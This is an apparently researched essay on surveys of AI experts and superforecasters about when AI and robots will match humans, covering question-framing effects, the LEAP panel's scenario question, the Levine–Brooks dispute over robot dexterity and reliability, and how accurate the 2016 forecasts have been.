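For individual tasks, the effect doesn't always go in the same direction. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* compares the two framings for ten tasks. The fixed-years framing gave later dates for five of them, including transcribing speech, and the same dates for three, including reading text aloud. It gave earlier dates for the Taylor Swift song and for translating a newly discovered language. None of the ten was a physical task. Only a few dozen people answered each question, and they were split between the framings, so chance could easily explain the exceptions.

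Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019, when people asked for years expected human-level AI sooner than people asked for probabilities. They report this as 57% sooner, but that misreads a coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale. Since e to the power of −0.57 is about 0.57, the forecast time was 57% as long, or 43% shorter. The team tested many possible influences at once, and some will look significant by chance in such an analysis. They note that none of these results would remain significant after Holm's correction, a standard adjustment for this problem. The framing effect is still credible because it also appears in the other surveys.

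Nobody has established why the framing changes the dates. One possibility is anchoring, in which answers shift towards numbers mentioned in the question. The laundry forecasts fit this idea. The fixed-years framing gave later dates than the other framing in 2016, when the researchers asked about 10, 20 and 50 years, but earlier dates in 2019, when they asked about 1, 5 and 10 years. Both groups in 2019 were tiny, though, so this is only a conjecture.

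Wording had a much more extreme effect in a 2023 study that asked college graduates to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI. The median answer was 5% when they gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Those examples probably have much less effect on estimates for an event that people consider fairly likely, such as the development of a laundry-folding robot.

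### Tasks or occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL has appeared in all three surveys by AI Impacts and its partners:

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | FAOL, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

At the 10% probability level, the gap in 2023 was only ten years. Much of the difference is therefore in the later part of the curves, which depends heavily on extrapolation. The gap is real, but its exact size is uncertain.

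A third estimate from the same survey is much closer to the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues took each respondent's account of past progress in their own area of AI and extended it at a constant pace. The median area reached human level in 19 years, compared with direct forecasts of 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. The 19 years may be too long, since 60% of respondents said that progress had sped up during their time in the area. But AI could reach human level in most of these areas while still being unable to do some jobs.

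Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. If both questions describe the same event, the gap is purely an effect of wording. Respondents may also see jobs and tasks as less closely connected than the definitions suggest, for instance because they think a job requires deciding which task to do next. The researchers also point to the two differences in the questionnaire: the HLMI question assumes no major disruption, and the FAOL question follows questions about particular jobs.

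The assumption about disruption is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In Adamczewski's recalculation, FAOL has a 20% chance of arriving by 2051, and HLMI has slightly more than 50%. If disruption were the only difference, respondents would have to believe there was about a 60% chance that a war, an economic collapse or something similar would hold AI back by mid-century.

The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Respondents give a date for FAOL just after thinking about one of the last jobs they expect machines to master, while people who answer the HLMI question get no prompt to think of the hardest task. Changes between 2022 and 2023 fit this explanation. Among people who gave years, the 50% date moved about 32 years earlier for the last job and 38 years earlier for FAOL, but only 12 years earlier for HLMI. If question order is the cause, the FAOL answers could be more careful,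 because respondents had considered a difficult case, or too pessimistic, if that case distracted them from how quickly AI might improve in general.

Questions about jobs don't always produce such late dates. In early 2017 Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, asked when a computer might carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* gives 2061 as the AI experts' median date for a 50% chance, the same year as the 2016 aggregate for HLMI. Walsh asked about "most" professions, which leaves out the hardest ones, and he didn't require machines to be cheaper than people.

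Doubts about robots might also explain the late FAOL date, though no known survey has tested this directly and the available evidence is mostly against it. On this explanation, the word "occupation" makes people think of plumbers, nurses and electricians, while "task" makes AI researchers think of problems that a computer can solve.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues sorted the jobs that respondents had named as likely to be among the last automated. Computer and mathematical jobs led with 91 answers, followed by science (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49) and the arts, entertainment and sports (39). The healthcare group includes physical jobs such as surgery and nursing, but construction and repair work isn't among the top five groups. Respondents also gave a later date for AI researchers than for surgeons. As AI researchers themselves, they may overestimate how hard their own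 job is to automate, but that would still be a reason for late dates unrelated to robotics.

LEAP also gives some evidence that forecasts can be late even when they exclude physical work. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this agreement in 2050 if it happened. That is three years later than the date forecast for HLMI in 2023, even though HLMI includes all physical work. The comparison is rough because the panel, year and definition all differ.

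### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

The first wave of LEAP, in the summer of 2025, included a question about general AI progress. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Each description covered what AI could do reliably and for no more than a human professional's salary, whether or not anyone used it that way.

In the slow scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, but they are slower than most people and occasionally need help. AI can produce a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major-label release in a blind comparison. It writes respectable short stories, but a person has to rewrite its novels heavily. Human-run laboratories still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks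 and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

These abilities may not arrive together. If AI wrote prize-winning novels while robots still struggled with dishwashers, panelists would have to decide which mattered more. They were told to choose the scenario that fitted best overall, so their answers don't include separate forecasts for robots, songs or novels.

The institute asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress made. This is different from asking how likely each scenario was. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

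These numbers are predicted shares of a vote. Suppose every expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects some colleagues to disagree and predicts that 23% of the vote will go to rapid progress. The average answer for rapid progress would be 23%, even though no expert thought it was possible.

The blogger titotal shows that someone who does see a chance of rapid progress would also have to give a different number. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognize it, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share she expects is

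$$0.23\times 90\%+0.77\times 20\%\approx 36\%$$

The institute scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is 36%, even though she gives rapid progress a 23% probability. If it scored them by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, because that is the more likely of the two results.

Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster later said he had misread it. Some panelists probably gave probabilities and others gave vote shares. If so, the average mixes the two.

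The institute made the same mistake in its own publications. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), published on November 10, 2025, originally reported a "23% chance" of rapid progress, as did the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, noticed the problem, and titotal then raised it with the institute. By December 2 the institute had corrected both texts, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Copies of the first version remain online.

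The institute defends the question. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, adds that a stubborn panelist who will call progress "rapid" whatever happens can still usefully predict how the others will vote. But titotal replies that a single answer mixes a panelist's view of AI with her view of the panel, and suggests also asking directly for the probability of each scenario. That seems right, since a direct question would be easy to add and the institute could still score the other one. Karger also says the mistake has no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal accepts that one faulty question out of 18 doesn't invalidate the rest.

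Bouchard's original complaint was that even the slow scenario describes considerable progress, which could anchor panelists, leading them to treat that much progress as the minimum. Someone who expected AI to stagnate had to choose "slow" anyway. One of the report's authors replied that panelists understand what "best matching" means, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already come true. By 2026 robots had made pour-over coffee and loaded dishwashers in tests, so the scenario's description of robots now looks less ambitious than Bouchard believed. Whether the descriptions influenced the answers is still unknown. To find out, the institute would have to give different scenarios to a comparable group.

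### Where people studied and how senior they are

In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. In 2016, the 50% date was 30 years away for those educated in Asia and 74 years for those educated in North America. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that forecasts were about 38% shorter for Asia than for North America (their text gives 49%, again because of the logarithms). The 2019 result wouldn't be statistically significant after Holm's correction either, but the same pattern, which none of the surveys explains, appeared in all three and is hard to attribute to chance.

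The regional difference has only a small effect on the overall forecast. In 2023, people in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Correcting for this would raise their share of the sample by several percentage points and bring the HLMI date forward by less than a year.

Seniority seems to matter less. Grace and colleagues found that neither years in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on HLMI forecasts. This is reassuring, because researchers with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to respond. But each group in these comparisons had at most 65 people, so a difference of several years could have gone unnoticed.

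Where respondents had published made almost no difference to their forecasts for the physical milestones. Those from the two original conferences and those from the added venues gave 50% dates within three months of each other for laundry, LEGO and the 5 km race. Their dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) differed by about six years, which is small for a date 93 years away.

People who expect human-level AI early don't necessarily expect AI to match humans at individual tasks early. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two forecasts in 2019. Choosing respondents who are more optimistic on one question may therefore have little effect on the answers to another. Walsh, however, found that people who expected human-level AI earlier also thought more occupations were at risk within two decades.

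### Roboticists, superforecasters and the public

Walsh's 849 respondents were 200 AI experts, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of an online article about AI, most of whom were probably not experts. The table gives each group's median date for machines that can do most professions.

| Chance | AI experts | Robotics experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
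| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

The two expert groups are only four years apart at 50%, and the roboticists are slightly earlier at 10%. Even these small differences are imprecise, because respondents chose from a list that went from 2050 to 2075 to 2100, then "after 2100" and "never", and Walsh estimated the medians by interpolation. The dates 2109 and 2118 are beyond the last year on the list, so the gap between them means very little.

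The groups also largely agreed about which jobs were at risk. On average, roboticists thought machines could threaten 29.0 of 70 occupations within two decades and AI experts thought 31.1, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But Walsh asked about "a computer" and about professions in general, so his results don't show that roboticists and other AI researchers would agree about tasks such as folding laundry or wiring a house.

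The non-experts differed much more from the AI experts. They expected machines to master most professions 22 years earlier, and considered 36.5 of the 70 jobs at risk. 30% of the non-experts thought civil engineers were at risk, compared with 6% of the experts.

LEAP finds the opposite. In 2026 its experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, while the public expected this by 2037. The two surveys were run in different years and asked different questions. Their non-experts also differed, as Walsh recruited people already reading about AI and LEAP surveys the general public. Neither survey shows that ordinary people always expect faster or slower progress than experts.

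Experts and superforecasters mostly agree. In the first waves of LEAP, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts did. Murphy and colleagues also found small and rarely significant differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers. By the spring of 2026, superforecasters had become slightly more optimistic than experts about some milestones. They expected AGI in 2047 and success at eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while experts expected AGI in 2050 and success at those tasks by 2030.

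### People who answered twice

Zhang and colleagues could match the 2016 and 2019 answers of 49 people, all of whom had answered the HLMI question in the same framing both times. The group's combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, so the expected wait grew from 46 years to 57 even though three years had passed.

The sample was too small for the team to distinguish this apparently large change from chance. In separate tests of the two framings, respondents who gave probabilities had moved to significantly later dates (p = 0.03), but those who gave years had not (p = 0.86). One p-value of 0.03 from two tests is weak evidence, and a real change of opinion should appear in both framings.

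The new respondents in 2019 put human-level AI at 2060, compared with 2058 for the whole 2016 sample under the same method. Those dates are close, but the repeat respondents' answers suggest that some people may have become more cautious. The repeat respondents weren't typical of the original sample, though. Only 14% had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't answer again.

Opinion among people surveyed twice has since moved the other way, at least on a broader question. LEAP asked 264 experts and superforecasters in both 2025 and 2026 how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rate 7 and electricity 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, a change in the sample can't explain the rise.

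## Why specialists disagree about robots

The roboticists in Walsh's survey gave much the same dates as other AI researchers, but individual roboticists can disagree widely. In September 2025, two of the best-known roboticists published forecasts within two weeks of each other. Sergey Levine, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thought a robot could be running a household on its own in about five years. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thought it would take more than ten years before even a minimally dexterous humanoid had its first profitable use. The two agree on more than these dates suggest, and most of the gap between their forecasts comes from a few premises about data, hardware and reliability.

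### Forecasts and interests

Levine gave his date in Patel's podcast interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. He would have preferred to forecast when a "flywheel" starts, with robots doing work that people really want done and learning from it, which he hoped would happen within one or two years. Patel kept asking for a median date for a robot housekeeper, and Levine settled on five years. Shortly before, he had called a single-digit number of years reasonable if researchers were "a bit lucky" and everything went as planned. A median has to allow for bad luck too, so five years may be closer to his hopes than to his 50% date.

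In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual work as well as people and more cheaply within decades. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he repeated his March 2025 prediction that the dexterity of deployed robots would stay "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though he added that it might improve markedly. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in summer 2026, he revisited his forecast for a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He had expected an expensive version no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. He now thinks these dates may be too early because no lab has demonstrated the ability.

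Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have also taken sides. Scientific American quotes Huang on how long humanoids will take to become capable enough for everyday use, and Marcus made a forecast for 2026 in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | March 2025 | "A few-years-away problem" | Nvidia sells chips for AI and robots |
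| Levine | September 2025 | A robot runs a household alone by about 2030 | Co-founded Physical Intelligence |
| Brooks | September 2025 | No profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity for more than ten years | Co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots |
| Marcus | Late 2025 | Home humanoids in 2026 will be "all demo and very little product" | Co-founded Robust.AI with Brooks |
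| Brooks | January 2018, repeated unchanged in January 2026 | Dexterous robot hands generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040 | Robust.AI, as above |

Each forecast suits the forecaster's business. Physical Intelligence needs investors who believe that general-purpose robots are near. Brooks, who builds wheeled robots, complains that investors ask why he bothers with wheels when humanoids will supposedly take over most jobs in two years. These interests are a reason to examine the arguments closely, but they don't show who is right.

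Remarks that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight, and Brooks quotes several from a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article. In it, Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs the startup Weave Robotics, said the technology wasn't yet good enough to realize the idea, and compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He explained this observation, now called Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Natural selection has improved sight, balance and movement over hundreds of millions of years, and they now feel effortless because they happen unconsciously. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and much less refined, so engineers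 should find it easier to copy. On this view, AI will be able to plan the wiring of a house long before a robot can install it.

Moravec's paradox has a mixed record on particular tasks. Recognizing faces and voices is an ancient skill, yet machines could do both long before they could write a decent essay. Running is much older than any trade, and a robot has outpaced the fastest humans, while no robot is known to have wired a house. Defenders of the paradox can reply that wiring depends on ancient skills of hand and eye. But almost every job mixes old and new skills, so someone who already knows the result can usually find a way to explain it with the paradox.

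The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox predicts anything, and thinks it reflects which tasks AI researchers find worth working on. Few of them study tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or too hard for both. The remaining tasks can easily make it seem that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa. A fair test would need a representative sample of tasks, including those that researchers find uninteresting.

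Levine accepts the paradox and still expects capable robots soon. He uses it to explain how his company's robot can fold a pair of shorts while remembering only the last second of what it has seen. He argues that a well-practiced movement needs little memory, whereas a hard mathematical problem needs a lot. Specialists can therefore accept the paradox and still disagree about when capable robots will come. At most it suggests which abilities will come first, not how many years apart they will be.

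### Data on touch and movement

Brooks's main argument is that if dexterity depends on touch, companies such as Figure and Tesla, which train humanoids on video of people at work, are collecting the wrong data. AI has learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text from huge amounts of data, but engineers first put that data into a helpful form. A speech program, for instance, typically receives sound that software has cut into slices of about 25 milliseconds and split into frequency bands, using techniques from decades of work on sending voices down telephone lines. People have also long been able to store and send pictures and writing, but they have no comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

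His best evidence that dexterity needs touch is an experiment from Roland Johansson's lab at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she drops matches and takes about four times as long. A human hand has roughly 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and no robot hand has nearly as many.

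The experiment does not settle whether robots need a sense of touch. The woman had learned to handle matches with touch and then suddenly lost it, while a robot could learn from the start to rely on other signals. She also succeeded eventually, though she took four times as long. That would be too slow for many factory jobs, but the LEGO and wiring milestones have no time limit.

One reader of the essay objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that she still can't do everything that other people can do with their hands, such as picking the right object out of a pocket she can't see into. Another reader suggested that infrared, ultrasound or other sensors might replace touch. Brooks said he didn't object to that and was criticizing only training on ordinary video alone. His claim is therefore narrower than the essay's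 title, and it wouldn't apply to a company that added sensors. A group at MIT has already built a glove that connects a person's hand to a robot hand. Touch sensors in the robot hand's fingers and palm record contact while the person guides it.

A third reader pointed out that skeptics once argued similarly that a machine couldn't master words without experiencing the things they refer to. Brooks admits that the success of language models surprised him too. But language models could learn from the text of the internet, and robots have no comparable source of data. Physical Intelligence concedes this in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, explaining that it has to create its own data on robot actions.

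Levine estimates that his company's robot data is between 10 and 100 times smaller than the datasets used to train models that handle both images and text. He doesn't know how much data robots will need. His answer to the shortage is the flywheel, in which robots collect data as they work for customers. If 100 people steer robots by hand for 2,000 hours a year each, they collect 200,000 hours of data a year. If customers buy 10,000 robots that work eight hours a day, the robots collect about 29 million hours a year. But robots have to be useful before anyone will buy 10,000 of them.

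Levine also expects robots to learn more from each hour of robot data than they used to, because general models start with knowledge from text and images. In TWIML AI's *The Robots Are Coming*, he argues that every new use of robots currently requires its own company or research lab. A general model would spread that cost over many tasks, and it might combine skills in unplanned ways. He gives the example of a robot that picked up two T-shirts by accident, folded one, and threw the other back into the bin when it got in the way, which nobody had deliberately taught it to do. The story is encouraging, but it comes from the company that built the robot, and a few such surprises don't show how often the robot makes mistakes.

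He is cautious about video and simulation, which other optimists put great hope in. He says that someone who watches sports for a year and is then told to play tennis will have learned less than someone who knew about the tennis from the beginning. Likewise, a robot has to practice real tasks before it can tell what matters in a video. In his view, simulation lets a robot rehearse but can't teach it anything new about the world. He and Brooks agree that watching people isn't enough, but they differ over how much real practice robots need and how quickly companies can get it.

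Experiments give the optimists some support. In 2024 Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that robots trained in a wider variety of places, with a wider variety of objects, did better in new places with new objects. The improvement roughly followed a power law, so each doubling of the variety cut the error by about the same proportion. In one afternoon, four people collected enough data to train robots to succeed about 90% of the time at two simple tasks in unfamiliar settings.

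Improvement that follows a power law can also require a lot of data. Suppose the failure rate halves whenever the number of training homes quadruples. Cutting failures from 10% to about 0.3% would take five halvings, which require about 1,000 times as many homes. Levine adds that researchers don't yet know which kinds of data bring which improvements. He thinks they could teach a robot 100 tasks instead of 10 by continuing with current methods, but he doesn't know whether this would also make it fast and robust.

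The data argument does explain which physical tasks robots have learned first. Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, says the usual training lacks force at the wrists, fine control of the fingers, a sense of touch, and precision better than one to three centimeters. These matter little for folding towels and T-shirts, but an electrician needs almost all of them to push a stiff wire into a terminal and tug it to check that it holds.

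### Hands, balance, batteries and price

Most robot hands are still grippers with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. Brooks says that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. But a robot may not need them. Physical Intelligence's robots fold clothes with simple grippers, and Patel writes that, during a visit to the company, one turned a pair of shorts right side out before folding them. None of the survey's physical milestones requires a human-like hand. Brooks is arguing against companies that promise a machine that can do any manual job, and the hand matters a great deal for such a machine.

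Specialists also disagree about how soon legged robots will be safe around people. Large humanoids stay upright by pumping energy into their movements, and a falling robot can swing a metal leg into anyone nearby. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass and puts about eight times the energy into such a movement. Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-size walking robot. Smaller ones are safer but too weak to help an elderly person out of bed. A commenter from the humanoid maker Agility Robotics replied that 24 months was a conservative estimate for a robot that can safely work next to people in industry. Wheels avoid most of the problem, except where the robot has to handle stairs or rough ground.

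In January 2026 Brooks also listed battery life "measured in minutes rather than hours" among the failings of humanoids, and said they couldn't recharge themselves. Batteries matter less for a laundry robot, which can stay plugged in, than for a robot that wires a new house, which has to move from room to room in a building that may not have power yet. Someone could bring charged spares, though.

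Both sides can cite the falling prices of robot parts. In his September 2025 talk *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks says that smartphones made cameras cheap, electric scooters did the same for motors and batteries, and household appliances led to $3 processors more powerful than the main computers of robots from 15 years earlier. He expects the savings to run out, however. Chips became cheaper as engineers made them smaller, but a robot's arm has to be big enough to lift things. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes his estimate that robots could perhaps become four times cheaper.

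A fourfold cut in price may be enough. A $20,000 home robot that lasts three years costs about $18 a day before repairs and electricity, and a $5,000 one costs less than $5. At those prices, a robot that could do the housework would be a bargain for many households in rich countries. Price is therefore a weak reason to forecast late dates, and it is irrelevant to the single-task milestones, which have no cost requirement.

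### Reliability over many steps

Small errors add up over long jobs in homes and on building sites. A robot that gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time completes the whole job only about 60% of the time (0.99^50). The table shows how the odds change as each step becomes more reliable and jobs get longer.

| Success per step | 50-step job | 500-step job |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 61% |
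| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95% |

If a task has ten times as many steps, a robot must cut its error rate per step roughly tenfold to finish the task as reliably. A robot that clears the table every evening in 50 steps, with a 99% chance of success at each, would fail on nearly three evenings a week. To fail about once in 100 evenings, it could make only about one mistake in every 5,000 steps.

Levine replies that many household mistakes are easy to notice and fix. If the robot repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 fails permanently, and its success rate at the 50-step job rises from about 60% to 95%. He compares robots with self-driving cars, which have taken far longer than early demonstrations suggested. A car can rarely make a mistake, correct it and learn from it, he says, because the mistake may be a crash. Most parents would let a child try washing the dishes unsupervised,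 but not driving. He also thinks developers in 2009 had much worse tools, since no car then could have worked out what a "slippery floor" sign implies.

This reply is more convincing for housework than for construction. Suppose a robot makes 300 electrical connections in each new house, and one in 1,000 is loose without the robot detecting it. About 26% of the houses would have at least one hidden fault. An inspector could find some of these faults before the walls are closed, and testing equipment could find more, but the robot can't repair a mistake it doesn't detect. Some household mistakes can't be undone either, such as mixing bleach with another cleaner or dropping a baby.

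The multiplication also assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often cluster. A robot that can't open one type of cupboard may do everything else perfectly and still fail every time in homes with that cupboard. Its average success rate could be high even though it is useless to some customers.

Companies can have people step in remotely when robots make errors, but this also becomes harder when many errors happen at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that they could go. So many requests arrived at once that some taxis had to wait, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Brooks uses this case to argue that such services depend on people more than passengers realize. Household robots would meet fewer citywide emergencies, but a faulty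 software update could cause thousands of them to fail at the same time.

### Whether AI will speed up robotics

The most ambitious argument for early dates is that AI will do much of the research. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that some experts expect an explosion of capabilities once AI improves AI development. This argument applies to robots only if software is their main limitation and building and testing them doesn't slow everything down.

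Suppose a project to build a reliable robot hand would take ten years, six for software and analysis and four for making parts and wearing them out in tests. AI that did the software and analysis ten times faster would shorten the project to 4.6 years. Making that AI infinitely fast would save only another seven months. Shortening the project much further would require AI to reduce the number of physical tests, for instance through better simulations, or companies to run more tests at once.

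General AI models already help robots in a more modest way. Anthropic tested its models and others as supervisors of a program that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements. The newer models were better at spotting actions that would fail. The strongest models improved results on tasks the program couldn't do alone, but supervision still made results slightly worse on other tasks. GPT-6 Astra's results on simulated chores also suggest that general models are useful mainly where specialized ones are weak.

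Brooks thinks that people who expect a sudden acceleration underestimate how slow research is. In August 2026 he wrote in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, he called this the "this time is different" mistake. His history of technology is a good reason for doubt, but people did all the research in it, so it can't show how long research takes when AI does a large share of the work.

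In LEAP's spring 2026 AGI forecasts, published in June, the median expert expects AI that could do such research in 2050 and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047, assuming it comes this century. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that the experts see a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To count, the AI has to outperform humans at only 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and it may cost up to five times as much as human labor.

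Some of these forecasts may already be too slow. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

The institute also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Its June summary mentions the question but not the answers, so it doesn't show whether panelists consider robots, data or energy the main obstacle.

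The AGI question leaves out electricians, cleaners and nurses, so the answers don't give a date for physical work. A robot could learn to fold laundry or wire a house long before AI can replace every lawyer and accountant. But AI that meets the definition could do most of the desk work of designing and programming robots. Someone who accepts 2050 for AGI could therefore reasonably expect capable robots in 2035, in 2055, or much later if physical testing is the bottleneck.

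### Definitions, facts and tests

Some of the disagreement would disappear if everyone forecast the same event. Suppose several thousand homes have a wheeled robot with two grippers by 2030, and it does the laundry and most of the cleaning, with a remote worker taking over twice a day. Levine could rightly say that the flywheel is turning, and Brooks could rightly say that nobody has built a dexterous humanoid and that the robot isn't autonomous. Brooks expects "plenty of humanoid robots" in fifteen years, but thinks that people will by then use the name for machines with wheels, grippers and any number of arms.

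Specialists already use "autonomous" differently. Epoch AI writes that autonomous robots deliver food in several cities. Brooks counts at least three people in every such delivery: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator in case of trouble. Both descriptions are accurate, but the number of deliveries that need the operator would be more informative.

Other disagreements are about facts, and future results could settle them:

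| Disputed question | Result that would favor early dates | Result that would favor late dates |
|---|---|---|
| Can robots learn fine handwork without touch? | Robots trained on video learn to connect wires and light matches | They stop improving, while the same robots with touch sensors get better |
| Do skills carry over to new places? | Success in unfamiliar homes keeps rising with more data | Each new kitchen needs its own demonstrations |
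| How quickly do rare failures disappear? | Calls for human help fall severalfold each year | Calls level off at several a day |
| Can AI shorten hardware development? | Teams design and test a durable hand in months | Software improves quickly, but hands still take years |

Holson has also proposed fifteen tasks that an eight-year-old can do, such as cleaning peanut butter off their own hand or hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that its robots had done several of them. This counts against the strongest claims about what simple grippers can't do. But the company trained its robots for the tasks after Holson published them, so the results are weak evidence of how the robots would handle tasks they weren't trained for.

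Independent tests would be more convincing, but someone has to pay for the robots and put every object back after each attempt, as It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends tournaments such as RoboArena, a community-run service that compares robot programs in pairs and rates them much like chess players. But some teams that volunteered to judge for RoboArena didn't complete all their assigned comparisons, which could distort the ratings.

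Published numbers also go out of date quickly. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) took its headline figure from Stanford's AI Index in April. That figure matches the 2025 winner's result in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, but the 2026 winner did far better.

The first forecasts come due soon. Levine's estimate of one or two years for a robot that does useful work for real customers runs out in September 2027, and Agility's 24 months end at about the same time. Sales figures and videos will be poor evidence of success, because companies can rely on a great deal of human help without showing it. A count of how often people had to step in, including remotely, would be much better evidence, but Brooks complains that companies tend not to disclose it.

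## How accurate the forecasts have been

The 2016 respondents were about right on how many of the 32 tasks AI would manage in the first six years after the survey, but much worse at predicting which ones. AI learned to answer questions and write code sooner than they expected, and to play games later. Their first ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026, and their score on physical and creative tasks depends mostly on whether AI can now fold laundry and write a bestseller, both of which are disputed. Experts also expected AI to be able to wire a house before it could do original mathematics, and that order now looks doubtful.

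### The 2023 scoring

Levermore (2023), who wrote the Rethink Priorities post on the 2016 survey, graded the forecasts with the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives two events an 80% chance each:

- The first happens, which costs her (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
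- The second doesn't, which costs her (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Her score is the average, 0.34, and lower is better. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33.

Levermore used the median answers from the fixed-probabilities framing. He judged that AI had publicly met 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023, while the experts' answers implied about 9. He checked what probability each forecast had reached after 5.5 years and rounded it down to the last one the experts had given. A task with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after seven therefore counted as 10%. (He rounded the four lowest forecasts up to 10%.) The verdicts in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* are enough to rebuild the score:

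| Probability counted | Tasks | Met | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

The average penalty is 0.21 (6.80 divided by 32). Over 70% of the total comes from six tasks that AI managed after the experts had given them only a 10% chance. Four of the six involve answering questions, explaining game moves or writing simple Python code. The other two are transcribing speech and creating a video of a scene from a new angle.

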